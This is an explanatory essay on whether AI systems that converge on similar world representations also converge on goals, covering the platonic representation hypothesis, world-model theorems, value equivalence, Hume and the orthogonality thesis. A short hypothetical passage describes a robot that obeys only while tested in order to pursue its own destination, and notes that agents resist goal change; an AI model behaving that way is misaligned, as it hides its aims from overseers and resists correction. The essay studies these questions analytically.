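# Whether AI systems that learn the same picture of the world also come to pursue the same goals

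## What it means for trained models to converge on a picture of the world

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers have found it among image models, among language models and, to a lesser degree, between the two. In 2024 a group at MIT proposed that it happens because becoming more competent leads networks towards one shared picture of the world. Agents, which are systems that choose actions, have goals as well as a picture of their surroundings. If the proposal is right, competence might also narrow down an agent's goals, or it might be compatible with almost any goal.

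### A robot with a map, a destination and a way of driving

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little so that the network's outputs score better on some measure, called the objective. Each complete training, or training run, starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, both determined by a single number called the random seed. Two runs can therefore have the same data, design and objective and differ only in the seed.

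When a delivery robot that runs on such a network points its camera at a street corner, the network's internal units respond with a pattern of activity, which can be written as a long list of numbers. That pattern is the network's *representation* of the corner. The individual numbers mean little across networks, because a second robot's network might encode the same corner with entirely different numbers and still treat it as similar to other corners and different from car parks. Researchers therefore usually compare representations by which inputs each network treats as similar.

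The robot's map stands for its *world model*, meaning whatever in the agent lets it predict what happens, including what would follow from its own actions. Besides a street plan, the robot needs to be able to predict that a left turn here leads to the bridge. The term is loose, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, and people apply it to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models of what actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model strictly as any approximation, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*.

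The destination is the robot's *goal*. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, here delivering the parcel. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else, such as stopping at the charging station on the way.

The way of driving is the *policy*, the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action *a* given the history *h* of observations and actions and the task *g*.

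A *reward function* gives a score to situations or actions during training, such as one point for each parcel a robot delivers. It shapes the robot's goal, but the two can differ. If every customer during training happened to have a blue door, the robot would earn the same points by pursuing customers or blue doors, so it could end up with either goal.

Language models usually go through two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Post-training then uses further examples and rewards to shape the model's character and its behaviour as an assistant. If the robot were trained this way, it would first learn to predict the next frame in thousands of hours of street video, and only then earn points for delivering parcels.

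### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT (2024) argue that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging towards "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of things. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are both shadows of the same fruit, and a good enough learner might recover the common source from either. The hypothesis has two parts, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that representations grow more alike as models grow more capable. The second is that these representations are approaching the structure of reality rather than some quirk the models share.

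Huh and colleagues measure how alike two networks are mostly by comparing which items each network places nearest to a given item. In an invented example, one network receives photographs of five items and the other receives their captions.

| Item | Nearest item, image network | Nearest item, text network | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | tennis ball | lime | no |
| orange | lemon | lemon | yes |
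| lime | lemon | lemon | yes |
| tennis ball | lemon | racket | no |
| racket | tennis ball | tennis ball | yes |

The networks match on three of the five items, so the score is 0.6. Chance would give 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. With *k* neighbours per item instead of one, an item's score is the share of its *k* neighbours that the two networks have in common, and the overall score is the average over all items. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores distances, so the racket counts as a match however far each network places it from the ball.

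Huh and colleagues used this measure to compare 78 image models and found that the models that did well on more of 19 test tasks were more alike. The weak models differed from one another in many ways. They then compared language models with image models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, with *k* = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image models, even though the language models had not been trained on images and only some of the image models had been trained on captions.

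The level of agreement was modest, however. The highest score was 0.16, which means the two networks shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also report that another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), at first showed only a very weak trend. CKA compares the similarities among all pairs of items, including unrelated ones. They thought this too strict, since the precise similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter much.

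For the second part of the hypothesis they offer a proof in an idealised world. Events occur in sequence, and every kind of observation (pixels, words) corresponds one-to-one with events. The learner's task is to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

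log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information, and it is large when *a* and *b* turn up together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Because the observations correspond one-to-one with events, a learner that receives only images and a learner that receives only text arrive at the same similarities. Colours give some support to the idea outside the idealised world: the statistics of neighbouring pixels and the representations of colour words in language models both yield a layout close to the one that human perception gives.

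The one-to-one assumption is strong. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". When two kinds of data carry different information, they expect models trained on them to agree only to the extent that the data share information.

### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues propose three convergence pressures, which are features of training that push separate networks towards the same solution.

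Training on more tasks narrows the range of representations a model can use, because each task and each piece of training data rules out those that cannot handle it. A robot that only has to follow a white line can encode streets in countless ways, but far fewer encodings will work if it must also read signs, avoid cyclists and find a door in the dark. Text prediction is an extreme case, since a model needs some competence in almost everything people write about to continue arbitrary text well. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) adds theoretical support. In its account, a shared representation can emerge as long as the tasks together cover the underlying structure of the data, even under tight energy limits, where Huh and colleagues had expected networks to diverge. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument covers only systems that must do well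 at many tasks. A program that only predicts protein shapes may get by with shortcuts of its own.

Model capacity limits which representations a network can learn. If one representation is best for the usual training objectives, small networks may be unable to express it, and two of them may learn different approximations. Larger networks can express more, so they are more likely to learn the best representation and therefore to converge. This argument assumes that there is a single best representation. If several are equally good, greater size lets networks express all of them but gives no reason to expect two networks to learn the same one.

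Simplicity bias is meant to explain why networks that could represent the same data differently would converge. Training tends to find simpler solutions among those that fit the data, partly because engineers add penalties such as weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and partly because networks tend to learn this way even without penalties. Huh and colleagues suggest that the bias is stronger in larger networks. A large network could represent dogs in a complicated way of its own, but training would steer it toward a simple one. There are fewer simple ways, so different networks would be more likely to settle on the same one.

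In a toy experiment, adding such a penalty made separately trained networks agree when more data alone did not. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained pairs of linear autoencoders, small networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Many internal codes reconstruct equally well, because the output stage can undo a change in the code. Without a penalty, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or on distances within the set tolerance, whatever the number of training examples, and none of 500 pairs did in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards (special starting conditions or a constraint on the weights had the same effect). Larger image networks agreed on neighbours even without weight decay. All 96 pairs trained on 250,000 pictures did so, contrary to the prediction that Shi and colleagues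 had registered in advance.

### The correction from Lausanne

Researchers have since scrutinized the evidence for convergence, with much of the work done at EPFL, a Swiss university. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić's group began by asking why a measure of similarity should give anything but zero for two networks with random weights that have never been exposed to any data.

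*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) traces the problem to two biases. The first comes from width, the number of values in a representation. The expected CKA score for unrelated representations is above zero and grows with width relative to the number of test items, so wider networks can score as more alike even when their representations are unrelated. The second comes from depth. Researchers commonly compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more opportunities to get a high score by chance. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, either bias can produce a trend that looks like convergence.

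The remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives the range of scores that chance alone produces. If the real score does not exceed a high threshold within that range, the corrected score is zero. Otherwise, the corrected score is the excess over the threshold, rescaled so that perfect agreement still counts as 1.

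Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of an image model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the image models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the original, since two networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods, but not the reverse.

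In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set of items from 1,024 to 15 million, and neighbour overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car is simply another car in both models. In a huge one, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Pairs of models that work on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. On this evidence, images and text have the broad categories in common. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend when capability is measured by reasoning tests, though the trend partly continues on tests of text prediction and common sense.

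Researchers still dispute whether models converge in global structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, and found that image and language models increasingly have the same links. But Shi and colleagues showed that about 88% of those common links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result mostly repeats the finding about local structure. Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction. When applied to the best match over all layers, it turned a rising CKA trend in one family of language models into a falling one (from 0.68 to −0.85). When the layers were fixed beforehand, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested, but only if they prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, since a different preparation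 could reverse it. Convergence in overall geometry is therefore unproven, but the Lausanne result does not rule it out.

### What the three arguments leave out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how networks encode still images and pieces of text. A world model must also predict the effects of actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such models as largely unexplored. Models that encode inputs similarly also may not act similarly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights, finds that they are similar mostly in how they process inputs, and that this similarity does not extend to the computations that turn those inputs into decisions.

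Suppose the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, and two delivery robots from separate training runs represent every street, sign and cyclist alike. Even a perfect neighbour score would carry no information about where either robot is going. Task breadth, capacity and simplicity bias are arguments about how a network comes to represent facts about the world, and in the idealised proof, representations converge on a table of which events occur together. As Huh and colleagues state them, none of the three arguments covers what an agent seeks. This leaves open whether becoming competent also determines an agent's goals.

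## How world model, goal and policy depend on one another

According to Richens and colleagues, knowing any two of the world model, the goal and the policy lets one work out something about the third.

### Three problems, each with a different unknown

Planning starts from a world model and a goal and produces a policy. For example, a robot with a map and an address works out which turn is most likely to get it there.

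Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a world model and a policy. For example, an observer who has the map watches the robot turn down a road that leads only to the hospital and concludes that it is going there.

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* covers the remaining case, inferring the world model from the goal and the policy. For example, if an observer without a map tells a competent robot to go to the hospital and sees it turn left, the observer can infer that left is probably the better way to get there.

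| Problem | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | world model, goal | policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | world model, policy | goal |
| Richens and colleagues' theorem | goal, policy | world model |

A single observed action rarely determines an agent's goal or its environment. One left turn is consistent with many destinations, and one trip to the hospital reveals little about the rest of the city. Richens and colleagues point out a symmetry between these two inference problems. An observer needs to know the best policy in several environments to determine a reward function fully, and the best policy for several goals to determine an environment fully.

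### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, with probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that stay the same over time. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The environment has no reward function, so nothing in it marks one state as better than another.

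A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be combined into sequences, and a goal can include several alternative sequences, any one of which is enough for success. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The *depth* of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

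The agent's policy, which takes the goal as an input, has to satisfy a *regret bound*, which limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to some depth *n*,

P(success of the agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success of the best policy).

A perfect agent has δ = 0. An agent with δ = 0.5 has at least half the best possible chance of success on each goal. The theorem assumes nothing about how engineers built or trained the agent, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

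### Reading the map off the robot's choices

Suppose a left turn at a certain junction puts the robot on the bridge with probability 0.7, because the police sometimes divert traffic. A researcher wants to find this probability without inspecting the robot's software. She can only give the robot goals and watch its first action.

She gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can flash its blue lamp and then turn left at the junction ten times, returning after each turn, with *at most k* of the turns ending on the bridge. Or it can flash its red lamp and then do the same, with *more than k* of the turns ending on the bridge. The robot can't influence the police, so its best option is to flash the lamp for the likelier outcome.

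The researcher starts with a low *k* and raises it. At *k* = 6, "more than six" has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect robot flashes red. At *k* = 7, "at most seven" has a probability of 0.62, so it flashes blue. The robot switches at the median number of successes, which is close to the number of attempts times the unknown probability. Richens and colleagues estimate that probability by subtracting a half from the switching point and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function.

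An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but its error is limited. With δ = 0.5, it can back an outcome that is half as likely as the alternative, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would fall between 0.55 and 0.75. It could not switch at 5, because "at most five" has a probability of only 0.15, compared with 0.85 for the alternative.

In general, the error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

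|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ],

where *n* is the goal depth and a goal with *N* attempts has depth 2*N* + 1. For the junction, with P = 0.7, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Attempts | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Even a less competent agent must have a fairly accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. This holds for a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 1,000 attempts, because over that many attempts a small difference in probability makes one outcome much more likely than the other. But the guarantee is weak for rare events, because an agent can meet the bound while ignoring a transition that happens one time in ten thousand.

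The result does not hold for goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best for each goal, and Richens and colleagues prove that this knowledge puts no limit on any individual probability. If all actions had the same effects, any choice of action would be correct, whatever those effects were.

They tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents' training data grew from 500 to 10,000 random steps, the average error of the recovered model fell from 0.157 to 0.034 for goals up to depth 50. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case bound did not hold, but the average error shrank with depth at about the predicted rate. The experiment shows that extraction works, but because these agents planned with a learned model, which the extraction procedure could not see, it does not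 test whether an agent built without an explicit model acquires one.

### Partial views and causes

The theorem requires the agent to see the full state of its environment, which robots in real cities cannot do. It also shows only that the policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes several of the conditions. It requires low regret only on average over a set of tests, and it allows agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. When an agent sees only part of its surroundings, low regret no longer guarantees that an observer can recover the hidden dynamics, because different hidden worlds can produce the same behaviour. But low regret does require memory. For example, a robot might reach the same junction either after passing a "bridge closed" sign or after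 passing no sign. If the two histories call for opposite bets, a robot that cannot tell them apart must lose one of the bets.

Nayebi also proves a form of representational convergence. If two agents' regret on the same set of tests approaches zero, and their memories draw only the distinctions those tests require, then their memories must be relabellings of each other. This supports the task-breadth argument, but the memories can differ if the agents face different tests or if their memories have room for extra distinctions. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations when the difference never affects how well it meets its goals.

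Adapting to a changed world takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Suppose roadworks and traffic jams always appear together in a city. The same transition probabilities can fit whether roadworks cause jams or jams attract road crews. A robot can deliver parcels all over the city without knowing which is true while nothing changes, but it needs to know in order to plan its routes after the council bans roadworks.

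Richens and Everitt note that an agent's causal model can be used to find policies for any given objective, and Richens and colleagues make a similar point about accurate world models in general. Such a model therefore does not favour one objective over another.

### Two robots that swap destinations

In the theorem, the researcher supplies every goal. In Zhu's formulation of the generalist agent problem, the task and its reward function also come from outside, and the agent has to infer only the environment. Neither framework includes a goal of the agent's own.

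Imagine two robots, Ada and Ben, with the same goal-conditioned policy π. Given the same history and the same goal, they take the same action, so the researcher's queries recover the same map from both. The robots differ only in what they do when nobody gives them a goal. Ada drives to the bakery and Ben to the harbour:

π_Ada(a | h) = π(a | h, bakery)

π_Ben(a | h) = π(a | h, harbour)

If we swap the destinations, so that Ada drives to the harbour and Ben to the bakery, their answers to the researcher's queries stay the same, as do their regret and the recovered map. Both robots are also as good at reaching their new destinations as their old ones. Competence across many supplied goals therefore determines the world model, but not which goal each robot pursues when no one supplies one.

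One could object that the regret bound measures obedience as well as ability. A robot that has a perfect map but always drives to the harbour, whatever the researcher asks, will not meet the bound, and the procedure will recover nothing reliable from it. The theorem therefore applies only to agents that carry out the goals they are given, and perhaps such agents do share the final goal of doing as they are told.

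But an agent can follow instructions for different reasons. Ada might value obedience for its own sake, while Ben obeys because obedient robots get charged and a charged robot can reach the harbour. As long as both comply with the researcher's queries, both satisfy the bound. The difference in their goals would show only in situations that the queries leave out, such as a day without instructions or an order that would permanently cut Ben off from the harbour. The theorem establishes that an agent acts on the goals it receives, at least when tested, but not why it does so.

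### When the goal shapes the map

Ada and Ben needed a complete map because the researcher could send them anywhere. A robot with one narrow task can manage with a much less complete map, and what the map can leave out depends on the task.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Many planning methods judge a policy π by repeatedly computing

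T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

the expected reward for acting in state *s* plus the value *v* of the state that follows, reduced by a discount factor γ. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions *v*, if this computation gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in the sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions can plan equally well with either model, even if one of them is wrong about the world.

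Suppose a turn leads to a bridge with probability 0.6 and to a tunnel with probability 0.4. For a parcel robot, each crossing is worth 5, so the turn is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. A model with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 5, as does a model that merges the bridge and tunnel into a single "river crossing". For a robot that photographs boats, the bridge is worth 10 and the tunnel 0, so the turn is worth 6, but the model with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 gives a value of 1. The parcel robot can still plan well with that model, but the photography robot would avoid a good turn.

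As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain adequate, until only the true one is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 1,900 independent numbers describe the transitions. If the policies cover every action and the agent needs *k* independent value functions, the bound derived by Grimm and colleagues leaves at most 20 × (100 − 5*k*) of those numbers free, which is 1,000 for ten functions and none for twenty. Richens and colleagues also conclude, by a different route, that a wider range of demands on the agent determines its model more closely.

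When a model is small, tailoring it to the task also improves performance. Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence with models trained to predict every transition, on tasks such as moving through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Those trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and in some comparisons their advantage was largest when the model had the least capacity. A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), describes the benefit as being able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Grimm and colleagues argue that the principle also helps explain the success of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose model learns to predict quantities such as values rather than to reproduce the whole game.

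Knowing the optimal policy for a single goal can reveal little about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an observer who at first treats all possible environments as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward function. With *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*ⁿ policies that assign one action to each state, and by symmetry each is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment.

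With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy reveals about 46 bits of information about an environment that takes 1,900 probabilities to describe. The amount is the same for every reward function that distinguishes at least two states, but which possible environments those bits rule out depends on the reward. For example, the best route to the bakery and the best route to the harbour contain equal amounts of information about the city, but partly about different streets. The result of Harwood and colleagues concerns what the policy reveals, and a robot may store more than that.

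### Can the map stay fixed while the goal changes?

Ada and Ben could swap destinations because their map contained both places in full detail. The parcel robot could not take over the photographer's job so easily, because if its model treats the bridge and the tunnel as the same, it will plan badly until it learns to tell them apart. Grimm and colleagues' framework includes the reward in the model, and MuZero learns its representation of the game together with the model that predicts values. Such a system has no neutral map that an engineer could combine with a different goal.

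For narrow agents, the goal often can't vary freely while the world model stays the same, because different goals can produce different world models. Finding two narrow agents with the same model would therefore be some evidence that they had similar tasks.

The assumption is much safer for broad agents, because the tasks an agent has to master can differ from its final goal. If Ada and Ben both had to make thousands of different deliveries during training, both needed to learn the whole city, whether they ended up wanting to go to the bakery or the harbour. Their final destinations therefore had little effect on their maps. The orthogonality thesis depends on this kind of separation between model and goal, but the separation does not show that every combination of the two is equally likely to come out of training.

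Even a broadly trained agent might not have the capacity to represent everything. It might still keep more detail about whatever matters to its own goal, so its world model could come to reflect that goal. A larger network has more room for details that matter less to the goal. Broader training and greater capacity, two of the pressures that are supposed to make world models converge, would therefore also make an agent's world model less informative about its goal.

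## Whether agreement on facts forces agreement on values

Two people with the same map can still drive to different places. But a city map leaves out much that a far more capable agent would know, such as how hunger feels, why people keep promises and what usually follows a famine. Perhaps an agent that understood the world well enough would also see what is worth doing, and all such agents would end up with the same goals.

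### The argument in four premises

1. Sufficiently competent agents come to have the same accurate model of the facts.
2. The facts settle what agents ought to do.
3. A sufficiently competent agent can work out what it ought to do.
4. An agent that knows what it ought to do wants to do it, more than it wants anything else.

If all four premises are true, sufficiently competent agents pursue the same things. The findings on representational convergence support only premise 1. Premise 2 moves from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, and premise 4 moves from those to claims about what agents want.

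Dropping premise 2 and counting moral truths among the facts in premise 1 would extend premise 1 far beyond what anyone has measured. Systems' agreement on which pictures are alike is not evidence that they agree on what matters.

An accurate map implies that a robot ought to turn left if it wants to reach the bakery, and right if it wants to reach the harbour. Ada and Ben agree on all such statements, but the argument requires an "ought" that holds whatever the robot wants.

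### No "ought" from "is"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then switch to how things ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, counts the paragraph containing this complaint among the most discussed in the *Treatise*. On the usual reading, Hume means that no statement about what ought to happen follows from statements about what is the case.

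Suppose a parcel contains insulin and the customer will die without it. These facts alone don't imply that the robot ought to deliver the parcel. We could reach that conclusion by adding the premise that robots ought to save lives when they can, but that premise already contains an "ought".

The logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that the claim is false as it stands, because a moral conclusion can follow from premises that are not moral. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. If that either–or statement counts as moral, a moral statement follows from a factual one. If it doesn't, it can serve as a premise alongside another factual statement, that tea-drinking is not common in England. The either–or statement and this new premise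 together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral statement.

Philosophers have repaired the claim in several ways. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), Pigden pointed out that the "ought" in Prior's first conclusion makes no difference to the argument's validity. We can replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument is still valid. Pigden's revised claim is that if a valid argument has an "ought" in its conclusion but none in its premises, that "ought" can be replaced in the same way. Prior's second argument is no exception, because one of its premises contains an "ought".

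Greg Restall and Gillian Russell, in *Barriers to Implication* (2010), changed the classification instead. They call a statement descriptive if changing only the standards of right and wrong could never affect whether it is true. They call it normative if, whenever it is true, such a change could make it false. Prior's "either–or" statement is neither, because it is true whatever the standards are if tea-drinking is common, but its truth depends on them if tea-drinking is rare.

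Suppose that some descriptive premises and a normative conclusion are all true in a given situation. Under these definitions, we can change the standards so that the conclusion becomes false while the premises remain true, so the premises do not entail the conclusion. Similarly, we could swap Ada's and Ben's destinations without changing their map.

The repaired is-ought claim shows only that premise 2 needs support from something besides logic. As Pigden noted, no interesting conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention them, yet hedgehogs exist and people can find out about them. Moral facts might also exist, and an agent might discover them without deducing them from a description of the world.

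### Reason alone does not motivate

In the same section of the *Treatise*, Hume also argues that morality influences what people do, that reason alone cannot, and that moral distinctions therefore do not come from reason. This claim is separate from the one about "ought" and "is", because someone could prove what she ought to do and not care, and someone else could be moved by a moral belief she had never derived from anything.

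The modern defence of this view, known as the Humean theory of motivation, relies on a difference in *direction of fit*. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper should change the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's.

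Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), distinguished beliefs from desires by what each tends to do. A robot's belief that a parcel has arrived tends to disappear when the robot sees the parcel still in the van. A desire that the parcel arrive tends to survive that observation and make the robot start driving. Smith then argued that acting for a reason means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Such a state is a desire, so he concluded that a belief alone is never enough for someone to act for a reason.

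Direction of fit also helps explain why the case for convergence is stronger for world models than for goals. If two robots disagree about where a bridge is, at least one of them is wrong and will drive into the river if it tries to cross. In every training run, such failures push the robot's belief towards the bridge's actual location. But a robot that wants to be at the harbour and ends up at the bakery has not learned that its goal was mistaken. Rewards in training can change what it wants, but that correction comes from whoever chose the rewards.

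Critics reply that some mental states might have both directions of fit. A person who sees a child in danger may be in a single state that represents the child as needing help and also moves her to help. Smith answers that the belief can persist without the motivation. For example, a severely depressed person may still believe that she ought to help but no longer feel any pull to do it. Some critics respond that she no longer sees the situation in quite the same way, and the dispute is still open.

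Agreement on values remains possible even if Smith is right that every action involves a desire, because his theory of motivation leaves open whether good reasoning would make everyone's desires alike. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that fully rational people with full information would come to have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances.

### The orthogonality thesis

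In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, the best-known statement of the view that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles. By intelligence, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". One of his examples is a superintelligent agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

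Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also argues the thesis does not depend on the Humean theory. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. An agent might also be so unlike a human that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

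In *General purpose intelligence* (2013), Armstrong defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

Armstrong begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines asking a similar agent, with unlimited resources, to design a realistic agent that pursues some goal G. If the designer can succeed, an intelligent agent with goal G can exist in our world. Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that for some goal G the designer must fail, and that a human society given a million years and every incentive must fail too. This makes the denial look implausible, but it doesn't prove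 that the designer would succeed.

Another of his arguments uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. A less intelligent agent with goal G could query the oracle about what each available action would lead to, then choose the action that best served G. Together they would form a superintelligent system that pursues G. The robots combine a map with a destination in the same way. The argument works as long as an agent's ability to predict can be separated from its goals.

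Armstrong also considers how people might build a superintelligence in stages. An agent with goal G that improves itself or designs a successor has a reason to keep G, since a successor with another goal would probably do less to achieve G. If all superintelligent agents converged on the same few goals, they would have to do so even when their makers knew about the convergence and were trying to stop it.

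### Possible, easy or likely

People use "orthogonality" for at least three claims:

- **Possibility:** highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist.
- **Equal ease:** such agents are about as easy to build as any others.
- **No correlation:** among the systems that people actually build, knowing how intelligent a system is gives no information about its goals.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers often mistake the orthogonality thesis, a claim about what is possible, for a much stronger claim. In a small poll by its author, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are unrelated or only extremely weakly related. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about what is theoretically possible, so the wording affected the answers. The essay concludes that Bostrom's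 and Armstrong's arguments support the claim about possibility but provide almost no evidence about what is likely.

Bostrom's and Armstrong's own papers largely support this. Bostrom says in a note that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy, and he expects simple goals, such as counting sand, to be easier to build than human-like ones. Armstrong expects the builders of the first such systems to aim at a narrow range of goals.

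The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that some goals are harder to compute than others, but holds that combining a goal with intelligence adds no further difficulty. This is plausible for a program that stores its goal separately from its planner, because a programmer can replace the goal without changing the planner. It's less clear for a neural network, which stores everything it learns in the same set of weights.

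| Argument | Possibility | Equal ease | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's two claims | answer an objection | no support | no support |
| AIXI can maximise any reward | supports it | only for designs with a goal slot | no support |
| An oracle can serve any agent | supports it | only if prediction separates from goals | no support |
| Agents have reason to keep their goals | some support | no support | no support |
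| Intelligent people differ in their goals | supports it at human level | some support | a weak hint |

Armstrong opens his paper with a list of brilliant scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian to murderous. The list is weak evidence, since he chose the examples himself and they are all human.

AI systems could all have the same goal even if intelligence and goals were completely uncorrelated. Suppose every company rewards its robots for delivering parcels, and all the robots, clumsy or clever, come to want to deliver parcels. Knowing how clever a robot is would then not help predict its goal, because they all have the same one. The conclusion that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something strange also requires the assumption that training picks a goal more or less at random from all possible goals. Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argues for that assumption.

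### If moral facts can motivate

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. But realism alone would not make intelligent agents share the same goals. According to Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it would have to compel the agent to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute each part.

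If the whole combination held, it would be a serious problem for the orthogonality thesis. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible pairings of goals and intelligence levels, contrary to what Bostrom claims. Bostrom replies that an agent could be perfect at planning and still lack some other faculty it needs to understand moral facts fully.

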